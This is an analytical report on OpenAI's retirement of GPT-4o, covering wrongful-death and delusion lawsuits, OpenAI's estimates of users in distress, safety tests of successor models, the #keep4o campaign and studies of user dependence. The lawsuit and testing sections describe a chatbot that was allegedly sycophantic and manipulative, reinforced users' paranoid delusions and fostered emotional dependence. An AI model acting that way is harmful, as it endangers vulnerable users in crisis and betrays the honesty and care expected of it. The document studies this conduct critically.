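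Two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, and the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", Fortune (2025) reported. Lawyers for the father of the teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, say in Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that he formed an intense relationship with the chatbot and withdrew from other people. The three surviving plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused or fed their delusions.

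OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times during the seven months Adam Raine used it, so the lawyers oversimplified when they told the court in their petition that all eight cases involved "the same version" of the model. To show that the design was at fault, they may have to establish which versions their clients used and what those versions had in common.

Other suits concern harm to people who were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o. According to the complaints, which Daily Journal describes, the model reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued over an ex-boyfriend who, she says, used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI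 Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). The model's speed in producing the reports is central to her complaint, but a newer model might have been just as fast.

### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve of the Californian cases under one judge and paused them until that judge was appointed. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raines had opposed it. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then.

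On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced their own cases against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these cases share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal, a small local news site (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

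None of this is a finding that GPT-4o caused a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that OpenAI must defend a suit by Soelberg's estate, but the judge was deciding only whether that suit should give way to a similar case in state court.

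National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes several unsettled legal questions facing the plaintiffs. Product liability law covers products, but OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". The company may also argue that the Constitution protects the chatbot's replies as speech, or that it is covered by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post on them. It is also hard to identify a defective part in a model whose developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. In a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product and declined to hold that its replies were protected speech.

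Because of these questions, the families could lose even if GPT-4o did contribute to the deaths. They could also win without showing that OpenAI should have withdrawn the model, for example if a jury decides that a proper warning would have been enough.

Three of the deaths described in the complaints happened before the August reinstatement, so it can't have caused them. Adam Raine died two weeks before the flattering update of April 2025, Amaurie Lacey on 2 June, and Soelberg two days before GPT-5 came out. If GPT-4o contributed to these deaths, OpenAI should have acted in the spring. *Gray v. OpenAI*, one of the twelve coordinated cases, bears more directly on the reinstatement. Austin Gordon, aged 40, died around the beginning of November 2025, and in her complaint his mother blames GPT-4o, which by then only paying users could select.

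One of the suits from October 2026, however, concerns a death more than two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If his family's allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o did not end the danger.

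### OpenAI's estimates of how many people are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated how many users show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare replies from GPT-4o with those from a version of GPT-5 that it had updated that month. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

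| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Reduction in undesired replies, updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

Gizmodo objected that OpenAI downplayed these figures by giving them as fractions of a percent when they represent a very large number of people. The groups may overlap, so the rows can't be added together, but more than a million people a week is still a large number.

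OpenAI acknowledged that the estimates are uncertain. The company defined the warning signs with clinicians' help and searched for them in users' conversations, and searches for something rare produce many false alarms. If 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,000 people by mistake, more than the 700 it should find. It may also miss people whose delusions sound reasonable in any single message.

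A larger problem for the critics' argument is that the figures cover all ChatGPT users, mostly on GPT-5, and include people who were already in crisis. About 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to a federal survey, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users whatever it does. The estimates show how many people may need a careful reply, but finding out how many GPT-4o made worse would require comparing its users with similar people who used another model.

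Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious, but a collection of troubling cases can't show how common such crises are. GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would appear in most cases from that period even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

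### Whether its successors were safer

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made progress in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. For the October comparison, the clinicians judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations against the behaviour that OpenAI wanted. Even on the suicide questions, where the updated GPT-5 improved most, it still gave about half as many undesired replies as GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI had designed the test and chosen which results to publish.

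OpenAI's automated tests complicate the case for removing GPT-4o in August. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the earlier GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated version. In conversations about emotional reliance, the earlier version did so 50% of the time. If OpenAI had refused to bring GPT-4o back, GPT-4o's users would have spent their first two months with the earlier GPT-5, which did badly on these tests, though perhaps less badly than GPT-4o.

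An outside test from that period found GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o in some respects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the test predated the October update. Single prompts also can't show how a model behaves after weeks of conversation, which is when GPT-4o caused most of the harm, according to the lawsuits.

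The team from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o tested something closer to that. They gave five models the same conversation, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional, and had people rate the replies. Models from Google and xAI did poorly, as did GPT-4o, so someone who left ChatGPT in protest could easily have switched to a chatbot no safer than GPT-4o.

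These tests support retiring GPT-4o after the October update more strongly than they support refusing to restore it in August. From October, OpenAI had a replacement that was much safer in its own tests, yet it kept GPT-4o in the model menu for another four months. By then OpenAI was sending sensitive messages to GPT-5, which should have reduced the risk. But the routing assessed each message separately, and a delusion can grow through messages that look harmless on their own.

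### Whether safety was behind the retirement

OpenAI's announcement of the retirement cited low use and improved successors. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The Journal did not name these people or publish any documents, so outsiders cannot check their account or how much weight the company gave this concern.

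Both explanations could be true. Falling use would have made it easier for OpenAI to remove a model it already wanted to retire. But the announcement does not read as though OpenAI had become more cautious. In the same post, it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" and said it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults.

OpenAI also had a legal reason to avoid mentioning safety. The hearing on whether to coordinate the lawsuits took place the day after the announcement. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict product liability, which the families also allege. A statement that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep could have become evidence against the company, so we can infer little about its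 motives from its silence.

If the Journal's sources are right, it matters when OpenAI concluded that it could not make GPT-4o safe. If it decided this in January, it acted fairly quickly by removing the model in February. If it had known since the autumn and waited for enough users to stop using the model, users' dependence delayed a withdrawal that OpenAI wanted partly for safety. Internal risk assessments, which the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand before trial, might show which happened.

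### The harm that removal can do

Removing the model also hurt people. According to Gizmodo, one user wrote on the day of the retirement that they were at work "alternating between panic and tears" because they had lost their AI partner. Another described a "serious emotional and creative collapse". If GPT-4o's most devoted users were unusually vulnerable, as the critics suppose, they were also the most likely to suffer when OpenAI removed it. Nobody has shown whether keeping the model or removing it posed the greater risk, and the answer may differ from person to person.

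This is a stronger reason to withdraw such a model carefully than to keep it indefinitely. In August 2025 OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o for existing subscribers only, told them that access would end in a few months, and directed those in distress to human help. Instead it set no end date, and over the next six months users grew more attached to a model they had reason to think they had saved.

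## The view that users were wronged

In its press release of February 2026, the #keep4o movement called the retirement of GPT-4o "strategic theft". The model's defenders say the retirement wronged them, because OpenAI had encouraged them to rely on the model, charged them for access to it and made promises about its future. Being upset by the retirement would not be enough, since a company can hurt its customers without wronging them. A café that closes, for example, may upset its regulars, but it owes them nothing beyond what they have already paid for.

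### The campaigners' case

The complaint goes back to the model's launch in May 2024, when Altman posted only the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. The campaigners say that OpenAI was advertising companionship and that they accepted the offer. Many later paid for access to a menu that included GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model without warning in August 2025. Altman then promised "plenty" of notice before any future removal, but in 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days.

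The campaigners also deny that any later model replaced what they lost. One Reddit user wrote that they had been able to communicate deeply "only with" GPT-4o, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. The #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file in May, asking the company to "stop destroying what already works". If the campaigners are right, longer notice would only have postponed their loss, which helps explain why they want the model itself back.

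The movement separately objects to safety routing, which it calls an "operational hijack" of a service people had paid for. It alleges that OpenAI also rerouted GPT-4.1's users in November 2025, while the company's status page showed ChatGPT as "fully operational". The campaigners want a "safety waiver", presumably a way for users to accept the risk and switch the routing off. OpenAI had announced the policy in advance, but that did not mean users had consented to it.

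The campaigners regard talk of addiction and delusion as a way of avoiding their questions. The movement says OpenAI taught people to trust GPT-4o, then called that trust a "psychiatric crisis" when it wanted to get rid of the model. The press release cites posts by OpenAI staff as evidence of contempt, including roon's hope that GPT-4o would die soon and an employee's invitation to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach on the day of the retirement. Staff jokes are not company policy, but they gave users little reason to think anyone took their complaint seriously.

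The movement has also made a written submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum. Inclusion in the database of submissions does not mean that the UN agrees with it. The post's writer, who wants Google to keep its older model Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuses companies of paternalism and argues that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutional backing over those whom a decision affects.

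The charge of paternalism applies to only part of what OpenAI did. Sending a distressed subscriber to another model for their own good is paternalistic, though it may still be justified. Retiring a model because few people use it is an ordinary business decision. But the campaigners are right that a user's state of mind doesn't affect the complaint about notice, because a company must keep its promises to unwell customers as much as to anyone else.

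The campaign has weakened its case by claiming too much. Lai analysed social media posts and took no brain measurements, but the campaign's press release presents her study as proof that losing GPT-4o triggers "neurological" grief. The campaign also hints in the release that OpenAI chose 13 February because Senator Elizabeth Warren had set that date as a deadline for questions about its finances. Warren wrote on 28 January, the day before OpenAI announced the retirement. But OpenAI had told developers in November that the ChatGPT version of the model would be removed from the API on 17 February, so it may well have been planning a February retirement before she wrote.

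### The remedies they want

The main demands would place very different burdens on OpenAI.

| Remedy | What OpenAI would have to do | Could it withdraw the model later? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Run the model until the notice period ends | Yes |
| Permanent legacy access | Run the model for as long as people want it | Only by breaking its commitment |
| A fixed snapshot of the last ChatGPT version | Give that version a dated name and offer it through the API | Yes, with notice |
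| A promise not to delete the model | Store a copy | Yes, since a stored copy gives nobody access |
| Release of the weights | Publish the model's files once | No |

The movement also wants a signed apology from OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI could easily apologise for the short notice, but the campaigners want it to admit to "calculated deception", which they have not proved.

The most detailed proposal is a paid legacy tier. In its case file, the #Keep4o Community suggests that subscribers pay an extra fee for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI would never update, with a daily allowance of, for example, 50,000 or 200,000 tokens. At OpenAI's API prices for GPT-4o, the smaller allowance would cost between $3.75 and $15 over 30 days, and the larger one between $15 and $60.

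Some subscribers would gladly pay that, but the allowance might run out quickly. ChatGPT reprocesses the earlier conversation each time it replies, so a chat of 20,000 tokens would use up most of the smaller allowance in two more replies. If the counter ignored the repeated text, OpenAI would bear the cost instead. Fifty replies a day in that chat would use a million input tokens daily, which would cost $75 a month before any discount for repeated text.

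A fixed snapshot would be a smaller concession. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports critics' complaints that the GPT-4o still in the API lacked the conversational depth of the version they had used in ChatGPT. In some of the posts that Wu classified, users ask OpenAI to preserve old versions as fixed snapshots. Preserving the version that ChatGPT served in late 2025 would have required no new training, but OpenAI would probably have shut it down in January 2027 along with the other snapshots.

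*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes how demand for GPT-4o's weights grew as hopes of getting it back in ChatGPT faded. A petition launched on 2 February asked OpenAI to release the weights and architecture for non-commercial research. By 11 October it had 472 signatures, compared with 23,930 for the older petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. At the end of July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. Failing that, it wanted at least a public promise not to delete the model.

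On 7 October a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive. The company would publish the trained model but keep its training data, methods and internal tools private, and it would have no further duty to run the model. BlueBeba accused OpenAI of calling GPT-4o too outdated to keep while treating it as too valuable to release. A model can be both, because one that few customers choose may still show competitors how OpenAI builds its products. The same article reports that OpenAI had not responded.

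### What kind of claim a user can have

According to Wu's summary, the preprint *Deprecation as dispossession* (Luo and Chen Ying Claude, 2026) argues that ending a model can dispossess its users by disrupting the relationships and habits they have built around it. It also argues that existing law and ethics do not deal adequately with such losses, and calls this a "civil rights gap".

Zhang (2026) makes a similar argument in *the deployment problem* by considering what legal recourse someone has after an update changes their AI companion. Contract law offers little, because the terms of service let the company alter the product. (A Plus subscriber who had just paid for a month when GPT-4o disappeared lost at most $20 worth of service.) Tort law, which covers wrongful injury, recognises no duty to preserve a chatbot's personality. Consumer law deals with what a company advertised, and no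 company advertised the particular friendship a user later formed. Zhang thinks these branches of law miss that the company kept its promise to remember its users, then destroyed the conditions under which they had made something of their own.

Zhang's solution, drawn from property law, would give users an equitable interest, which is a claim that a court recognises out of fairness even though someone else is the legal owner. If a company destroyed this interest without notice, its action would resemble constructive eviction, in which a landlord drives out a tenant by making the flat uninhabitable.

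The comparison to a tenancy fits some losses better than others. A tenant has a flat to themselves, whereas millions of people shared GPT-4o. A user's saved memories and conversations are closer to private property, and OpenAI let people keep their conversations when it removed the model. Even if a court accepted the comparison, users would not gain permanent access, because a landlord can usually end a monthly tenancy by giving proper notice.

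The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* makes a more specific civil rights claim. It describes GPT-4o as assistive technology for neurodivergent people and urges supporters to complain under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled customers. Losing the model may well have hit some disabled users hardest. However, federal rules under Title III generally do not require a business to stock special goods for disabled people, and OpenAI could argue that the same principle covers a model it has discontinued.

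Users have a better legal argument based on Altman's promise of "plenty of notice." American courts can enforce a promise outside a contract if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, they did rely on it, and breaking it would be unjust. Altman's promise fits these conditions fairly well, since some subscribers presumably kept paying and building their work around GPT-4o because of it. But "plenty" doesn't specify a length of time that a court could enforce. Even a court that sided with the users might award only a refund or a few more weeks of access.

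Ethically, a company can owe people care without having promised them anything. If it invites them to confide in a product every day, it can foresee that ending the product suddenly will hurt some of them, and only the company can warn them. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites Moxie, a companion robot for children, as an example of the distress that follows when a provider encourages attachment without preparing users for the product's end. OpenAI encouraged attachment less consistently. Altman invited it with his "her" post, but by August 2025 he was publicly uneasy about it.

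This duty concerns how a company ends a product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyses discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions, recommends that providers give users an explicit ending and help them turn towards other people. No major platform had designed such an ending when the paper appeared. Following this advice would help users move on from the model, but many #keep4o campaigners want help to keep it.

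### The case against a duty to continue

OpenAI says it retires models so it can concentrate on improving the ones most people use. The #Keep4o Community answers that a frozen model needs no training, so OpenAI would pay only to run it. This leaves out safety work, because people keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI could not repair the model itself if it had promised never to modify GPT-4o. The community points out that Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available on a paid plan, which shows that a legacy tier is possible, but OpenAI would be selling a model that families blame in court for several deaths.

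The small number of GPT-4o users is a weaker objection. A preference that few people hold doesn't justify keeping GPT-4o as everyone's default, but offering it in a paid tier would leave other people's ChatGPT unchanged. If Altman's promise obliged him to give subscribers plenty of notice, he owed it to a hundred thousand of them as much as to a hundred million. The number of users does matter when OpenAI is deciding how to use scarce chips and has promised nobody permanent access. In that case, it could reasonably sell a legacy tier or decline to.

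Releasing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running GPT-4o, but the company could never undo the release. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues for open models, yet accepts that developers cannot recall released weights or add safeguards later. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reproduces an industry letter that favours open weights but concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks". OpenAI's position is unclear from the press. Hindustan Times names it as a signatory of a letter opposing new restrictions, while IT-Online lists it among the companies lobbying for more.

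The opensource4o coalition thinks a release would be safe because OpenAI, in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, rated the model low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. OpenAI also rated its persuasiveness borderline medium risk. These ratings predate the March 2025 version that the coalition wants, and they did not cover the kind of harm that the lawsuits describe. OpenAI probably restored that version after the April rollback, and the Wall Street Journal judged the restored version still sycophantic. If it were released, anyone could run it without safety routing or parental controls.

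The petition for open weights notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has released the weights of two older Grok models, and concludes that OpenAI has no technical reason to refuse. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the safety objection. Few users could run GPT-4o at home anyway. The petition estimates its size at 200 billion to 500 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 400 to 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would need a company to host the model, and that company could also withdraw it.

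Keeping a private copy avoids nearly all of these problems. Storage costs little, and OpenAI could still keep a dangerous model from the public. According to Caswell (2026), *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, companies almost never completely delete a retired model, so a promise to keep copies would mostly formalise what they already do. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, covers the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

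Users' affection is not the only reason to preserve models. *ai model history is being lost* warns that the disappearance of hosted models harms research and accountability. Experts in the GPT-4o lawsuits, for example, may need to test the exact version that a user talked to. Storing a copy would not give the campaigners their companion back, but it would allow OpenAI to restore the model later.

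A duty to keep a model running would be most harmful if the developer discovered a danger after release, or if a government ordered the developer to shut the model down. Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers on 12 June 2026 after a US export control directive, according to Inosoft's *On official instructions, Anthropic Fable 5 is taken off the grid* (2026). A developer that had promised permanent access might have to choose between keeping that promise and obeying the order.

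A promise of notice is easier to reconcile with safety because it can include an exception, as OpenAI's API policy does. For ChatGPT, OpenAI could promise the 90 days' notice it gave o3's users and reserve the right to withdraw a model immediately if it publicly explained the danger. Without that requirement, a company could call any inconvenient model unsafe and skip the notice.

Some evidence suggests that notice helps. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a finding that people felt less loss when warned that an immersive interaction with an AI would end, particularly if they were more attached. Losing a companion after months of daily conversation may be harder to prepare for than the end of such an interaction. A longer notice period also gives people more time with a model that may be harming them. OpenAI could limit that risk by closing the model to new users when it announced the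 retirement and using the remaining weeks to help existing users move away from it.

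## What users depended on and whether newer models supplied it

What people relied on GPT-4o for determines how much a longer notice period or a better successor could have helped. Most of the evidence comes from people who campaigned to keep the model, because they wrote about it publicly and at length. They describe relying on it for work, companionship and a sense of being understood, often for more than one of these.

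### What the first protesters had lost

For Lai's study, two researchers read each of the 1,482 #keep4o posts she had collected from August 2025. They checked each post for ten kinds of reliance on the model and found at least one kind in 611 posts, or 41%. About 13% of all posts (192) showed instrumental dependence, and 27% (402) showed relational attachment. Both appeared in 6% (93), so nearly half of the posts that showed instrumental dependence also showed relational attachment.

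The researchers marked only 55 posts, fewer than 4%, for productivity, so the 13% coded as instrumental dependence is not the share of protesters who needed GPT-4o for work. Most of the other posts in that group seem to come from a category called "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued, confident and understood, and which applied to 143 posts. The study's codebook also lists one-sided emotional bonding under instrumental dependence, but that category applied to 325 posts, so it can't have counted towards the total of 192. If instrumental dependence means relying on the model to get things done, posts about attachment outnumbered posts about work by about seven to one.

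The complaints about GPT-5 show why a more capable model did not satisfy these users. One wrote that they didn't care if the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Another, who had named their companion Hugh, regretted never getting to say goodbye.

The seven-to-one ratio describes posts under a protest hashtag, and a small group wrote many of them. Ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79. Of the 598 replies, 231 went to Altman, and people writing publicly to a chief executive probably choose the words most likely to persuade him. A business whose prompts had stopped working was more likely to contact OpenAI's support staff or quietly adjust, so posts under the hashtag probably underrepresent instrumental dependence.

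### Whether losing the choice led to claims about rights

Lai also asked why private losses had become a collective protest. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for people's tendency to resist when someone openly takes away a freedom they had. If reactance contributed to the protest, users who described the removal as something OpenAI had forced on them should have talked more about their rights than other users did.

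To test this, Lai searched the posts for words and phrases. She used one list to score lost choice from 0 (no mention) to 3 (the language of force), a second to find claims about rights, with words such as "consent" and "democracy", and a third to find grief and betrayal. The table gives her results for rights. The counts in the third column are calculated from her percentages.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Posts that also claimed rights | Share |
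|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a sudden change ("without warning") | 1,410 | about 210 | 14.9% |
| Explicit ("can't choose") | 41 | 6 | 14.6% |
| Coercive ("forced") | 31 | 16 | 51.6% |

Lai's main result combines the last two rows. Of those 72 posts, 22 (30.6%) claimed rights, compared with 14.9% in the first row. Posts with explicit or coercive language were therefore about twice as likely to claim rights (risk ratio 2.05). The ratio for grief and betrayal was only 1.12, and the data are compatible with no difference.

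The second row shows that rights came up no more often than usual in posts with explicit complaints about choice. The whole effect comes from the 31 posts in the third row. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Even that range assumes that the posts were independent, which is doubtful because a few accounts wrote so many of them. Lai herself calls the jump suggestive.

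The word lists also missed most of the relevant posts. The two researchers had judged every post for lost choice as well, and judging by Lai's error rates, they found explicit or coercive complaints in about 340. The list caught about 42 of these and flagged another 30 posts that the researchers had not marked. So the first row, the comparison group, contains roughly 300 posts in which the researchers found the complaint it is supposed to lack. This could make the link look weaker or stronger than it is. Comparing the researchers' own judgements of lost choice and rights claims would be a better test.

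People who felt forced into the change were probably more inclined to talk about rights. No analysis of protest posts can show whether they would have accepted the change if OpenAI had left them a choice.

### What the campaign asked for over eight months

Wu's much larger collection runs from August 2025 to March 2026 and includes posts in 38 languages. The most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, followed by the model's style. Users' rights and fair treatment (29% of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason), the lack of an equivalent (28%) and wider public or ethical value (25%) were close behind. Only 11% cited personal help with things like work, study or daily life, or a history of working with the model. Of those posts, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship, which fits the overlap that Lai found.

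Wu also sorted the demands made in 27,560 posts. A post could make several demands. In 46% of the posts, users wanted OpenAI to answer for what it had done, for example by explaining its decisions or apologising. In 42%, they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained, in 21% they objected to routing and other changes in how the model behaved, and in 20% they wanted more control. Only 12% included a request for a fairer transition, such as more time to adapt or a better substitute, and 1% included a request for compensation or another specific remedy.

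Campaigners also mentioned other models in more than the 2.3% of posts that were mainly about alternatives. Under Wu's rules, a post that called a rival worse than GPT-4o usually counted as being about GPT-4o's value.

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only part of its work. Wu compared the reasons that five language models and one person assigned to a sample of 200 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, and was lowest for personal help and shared history. Nobody had run the same checks on the themes or the demands when Wu published, so the small gap between the two leading demands means little.

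It is also unclear where Wu's data came from. In its case file of May 2026, three months before Wu's paper, the #Keep4o Community reported an analysis of 61,846 posts, the same number as in Wu's study and from the same eight months. Both analyses used a language model to sort the posts into themes, claims and reasons. They almost certainly share a dataset, because people keep deleting posts and closing accounts, and two independent searches would be very unlikely to return the same number. Neither mentions the other, and Wu's paper contains no statement of interests. Wu may have given the campaign early results, or the campaign may have collected the posts. Wu could clear this up by stating who collected them and whether the author has any role in the campaign.

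Some results also depend heavily on how the posts were sorted. In both versions, about 36% of posts that gave a reason mentioned a trusted relationship. But the number saying that no substitute was good enough was 2,551 (18%) in the campaign's version and 6,448 (28%) in Wu's. The finding about substitutes is therefore less robust than the finding about relationships, though it matters more for judging whether newer models filled the gap.

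### The campaigners' survey

Two campaigners, Duchesne and Xu (2025), asked users directly about substitutes in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, which reports answers from 645 people, most of whom had used GPT-4o. They wrote the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Both disclose that they belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. They published their questions and analysis code.

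About two-thirds of the GPT-4o users in the survey reported a disability or health condition. Of these, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Among 78 autistic users, 87% said they could talk to it naturally without having to "translate", and 54% valued its predictable way of responding. This kind of reliance doesn't fit neatly under work or friendship, and a change in the model's behaviour could disrupt it even if most people thought the new behaviour was better.

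The survey's strongest evidence on substitutes comes from 244 people with conditions who still used GPT-4o. About 90% had looked for another model to meet their needs, and about 95% of those, or roughly 208 people, had not found an adequate one. They had tried Gemini, Grok, Claude and the GPT-5 models, among others. The #Keep4o Community reports that everyone who tried GPT-5.2 found that it did not meet their accessibility needs, but doesn't say how many people tried it. Duchesne and Xu's follow-up survey ran from 2 to 6 February 2026, just after OpenAI announced the retirement.

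These figures are weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general. Duchesne and Xu recruited people through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, where people who had switched happily to GPT-5 had little reason to be. Duchesne and Xu also told recruits that their answers would support advocacy and legal analysis, which gave those who wanted the model back a reason to describe its loss in strong terms.

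One result suggests that such feelings affected the answers. Duchesne and Xu asked people to rate their wellbeing and ability to function from 1 to 10 for three periods. Current users with conditions recalled an average gain of 4.1 points while access to GPT-4o was stable, then an equal loss after 7 August 2025, though they still had GPT-4o when they answered in December. Routing may have harmed them as much as the model had helped them, or they may have remembered the earlier period as better than it was.

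The paper also compares the link between relying on GPT-4o and feeling better with the effect of antidepressants. Drug trials compare people who take a drug with people who take a placebo, whereas this survey asked the same people to rate both how much the model helped them and how much their lives had improved. Someone who believes in the model will tend to give high ratings to both.

### A trial outside the campaign

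Researchers at MIT and OpenAI had studied dependence on ChatGPT before anyone campaigned about GPT-4o. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, published in March 2025, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

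People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to be more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. They did assign the type of conversation, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, which suggests that people don't need to confide in a chatbot to become dependent on it.

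The trial did not test whether GPT-4o produced more dependence than another model would have. It also lasted only four weeks, whereas many campaigners had talked to GPT-4o for a year or more.

### Why the share of dependent users is unknown

Estimating what share of GPT-4o's users depended on it would require a representative sample of those users. Lai and Wu started from people who posted under a protest hashtag, as did Duchesne and Xu in part, and *The GPT-4o Shock* did not use a random sample. The trial's participants were volunteers who used ChatGPT because the researchers asked them to.

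The number of campaigners gives only a very low minimum for how many people depended on GPT-4o. Even if each of Wu's 6,270 accounts belonged to a different person who depended on the model, they would make up fewer than one in 100,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. The true number could be many times higher, since most people never post about a software change, even one that upsets them.

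OpenAI's published figures don't measure how many users depended on GPT-4o. Its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment covers ChatGPT as a whole. Its figure of 0.1% counts people who chose GPT-4o on a given day, although PiunikaWeb (2026) reported it as the share who "still rely on" the model. Some people choose a model out of habit and could easily do without it. Others may have depended on GPT-4o in 2025 without ever choosing it, because it was the default.

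OpenAI could have produced a reliable estimate by surveying a random sample of GPT-4o users before August 2025 and following them through the switch. It may still be able to estimate part of this from its records by counting the regular GPT-4o users who left ChatGPT after the switch or stopped having the kinds of conversation they used to have.

### Testing whether the empathy had gone

Campaigners often said that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in 2026 by running the same emotional conversations with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5).

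A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included a recent bereavement, panic attacks, a lonely retiree who grows dependent on the chatbot and a user who tries to guilt-trip it into giving unsafe medical advice. The psychologist also wrote the user's ten messages for each scenario in advance, so every model received the same ones. The researchers gave all three models the same short instruction to be supportive, warm and honest about their limitations. They ran every scenario five times on each model, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

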